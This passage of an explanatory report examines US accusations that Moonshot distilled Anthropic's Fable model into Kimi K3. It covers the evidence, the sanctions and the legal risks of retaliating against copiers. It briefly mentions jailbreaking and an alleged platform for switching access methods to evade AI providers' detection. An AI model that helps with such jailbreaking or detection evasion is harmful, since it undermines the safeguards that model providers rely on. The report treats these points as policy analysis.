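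Johnson explains that a second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the US standards agency, NIST, define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that open models depend on. NIST would then write voluntary standards for preventing such attacks. Johnson lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the countries of concern, and The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026) adds Cuba. The bill went to a House committee in October.

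### The accusation against Kimi K3

In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House had already accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) summarises the alleged methods as proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The White House promised to share information with AI companies and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. The memorandum didn't impose any penalties.

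The accusation became more specific after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. According to AFP's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he also claimed that Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between access methods to avoid detection. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired advanced Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand, but this allegation concerns export controls and isn't evidence of distillation.

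Kratsios didn't publish the information. The public evidence was weaker:

| Evidence | How much it supports the accusation |
|---|---|
| K3 sometimes says it is Claude | Some support for training on Claude's words, but these could have come from public conversations |
| Moonshot's alleged exchanges with Claude | If true, Moonshot had the answers, but they don't show how much K3 gained |
| "Watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones | Potentially strong, but nobody can assess it without the test and its error rate |
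| K3's performance | Very little, since a good model can result from good research |

The evidence for the first row includes a statistical analysis as well as a screenshot. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes the analysis, by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That is too often to be a single freak reply, but the pattern could still come from training on public conversations.

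Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the authorities were "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to AFP. He names no model or test in the quoted remark, and he might be using "watermarks" loosely, for anything from a statistical watermark to models using each other's names.

Some experts also questioned whether a model as recent as Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3 appeared. That is little time to build a model around Fable's answers, but it might be enough to use them in the last stages of training, so the timing mostly casts doubt on how much Fable contributed. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for longer.

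Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that the company told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. This doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can both improve the architecture and train on a competitor's answers. Researchers quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, pointed to the lack of evidence, and some praised K3's technical innovations.

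China's government has answered such accusations in general terms, attributing the country's progress to domestic research, investment and international cooperation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Beijing also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to hold back Chinese AI. An American company may also have distilled a Chinese model. The same article relays a report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's openly available Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

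Just Security, which supports sanctions, acknowledges that the public debate has relied on disclosures by the companies that say they are victims. It adds that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any laboratory's work. The accusation that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers is plausible, especially given the detail in Anthropic's later report. No public evidence proves the stronger claim that K3's abilities come from Fable.

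### Sanctions for stolen secrets

In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies over the documents that Ding took from Google. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) describes this as the second use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act and the first against Chinese entities. Americans may not invest in the companies or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

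The sanctions were based on a looser standard than Ding's trial. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the State Department's finding that Ding's company "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft. The other four firms are MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that bought shares in Ding's company, and three entities linked to it. The published account doesn't accuse these four of copying anything. The government can therefore sanction people who gained from a copy without proving in court what they intended.

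China's commerce ministry said that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. A week after the American sanctions, it published draft rules for punishing foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets. Steptoe explains that the ministry could bar offenders from investing, trading or entering the country, and could act on a "real threat" to China's interests before any harm occurred. Like the sanctions, the rules would treat a commercial dispute as a matter of national security.

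According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the US had not added any Chinese company to the Entity List over distillation by 15 October. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres, whether or not they use distillation. The Business Times's unnamed sources suggest that the AI companies' own safeguards may already have had more effect than the accusations. One said the safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model.

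### Striking back at a copier

Suppose the parcel firm can't get help from a court, so it adds code that erases the disk of any unapproved computer on which the program runs. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids anyone to intentionally damage another person's computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting code, and it has no exception for victims of theft. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar offence. The firm could be prosecuted, and it could also be sued, possibly by the thief.

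The damaged computer may not belong to the thief. In 2014 FTDI, a Scottish chip company, released a software update that stopped computers from recognising counterfeits of its chips. Many people had bought devices without knowing the chips inside were fake, and FTDI withdrew the update after they complained. If the parcel program wiped a customer's backup server, the firm would be in a worse position than FTDI, because it would have destroyed an honest customer's data.

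Some Sony BMG music CDs installed hidden copy-control software that left buyers' computers open to attack, even if the buyers had made no copies. Customers discovered this in 2005. Sony BMG recalled discs, faced lawsuits, and agreed in a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission to pay up to $150 for repairs to each damaged computer.

Milder responses carry less legal risk. A program that only refuses to run damages nothing else, and its owner is safer still if the licence explains when it will stop. A program that reports its location carries an intermediate risk because it runs code on a stranger's computer without permission. An American bill of 2017 would have protected people who used such beacons from prosecution if the beacons didn't destroy data or impair the computer, but Congress never passed it. Secretly giving suspected distillers worse answers is also risky for a model's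 owner, because a wrongly suspected customer who paid for the better model could complain of breach of contract or deception.

### Detection methods that stay secret

An owner who goes to court may have to reveal how the detection works. Sega tried to avoid this in its case against Accolade. It showed the judge two modified cartridges as evidence that Accolade could have made compatible games without triggering the false notice, but it wouldn't let Accolade's engineers examine them. The appeals court didn't accept the cartridges as proof that Accolade had a real alternative, because competitors couldn't use a method they didn't know about.

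Criminal courts have had to decide whether defendants may examine secret software used against them. After the FBI used such software to identify visitors to a hidden child-abuse website, Jay Michaud, one of the people charged, asked to see the full code. The government refused, and in 2016 the judge excluded the evidence the software had produced. Prosecutors later dropped the case to keep the method secret. Other judges allowed evidence from the same operation without full disclosure. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave the defence's experts access to the source code of a DNA-analysis program under a confidentiality order.

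An AI company could ask for similar protection. A judge can allow only the other side's lawyers and independent experts to see a watermark key or a set of fingerprint questions. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive also lets courts limit who sees the evidence, although at least one person from each party must have access.

The opposing side must still be able to test the method. US federal courts admit expert evidence only if it results from reliable methods, and a judge may consider the known error rate, among other things. An owner who reports that a watermark test had a one-in-a-billion chance of a false positive should expect questions about how many models the owner tested, whether the matches were independent, and whether anyone could have planted the mark.

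Sanctions avoid much of this scrutiny. Just Security notes that the undisclosed records officials rely on, often including classified intelligence, hold up well legally but can leave the public unable to judge the evidence. If the Treasury sanctioned a company over the watermarks Bessent mentioned, the company might never learn which test it had failed.
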